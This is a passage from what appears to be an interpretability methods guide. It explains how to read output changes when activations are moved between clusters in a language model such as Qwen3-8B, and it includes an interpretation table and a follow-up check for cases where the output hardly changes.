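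Steps 4 and 5 require plotting absolute changes in the output as well as the relative changes that Janiak and colleagues plotted. Dividing each curve by its final value makes a path that barely affects the output look as important as one that reverses the prediction.

| Activations near the boundary | Output along the path from A to B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Jumps near the gap | Separate clusters that later layers treat as different categories |
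| Few | Changes evenly | Separate clusters, but later layers respond to position on a continuous scale |
| Many | Jumps | One continuous cloud that later layers divide into categories |
| Many | Changes evenly | A continuous property, with a boundary that comes from the clustering program |
| Few or many | Hardly changes | A difference that later layers ignore or repair |

The last row needs a further check because Qwen3-8B rebuilt its clusters within a few layers. If the output hardly changes, the analyst should check whether the moved activation returns to cluster A at later layers. If it does, the model may have recovered the original information from other positions, and repeating the move at every later layer would prevent that. If the activation stays in cluster B and the prediction does not change, that prediction does not depend on which of the two clusters the activation is in.
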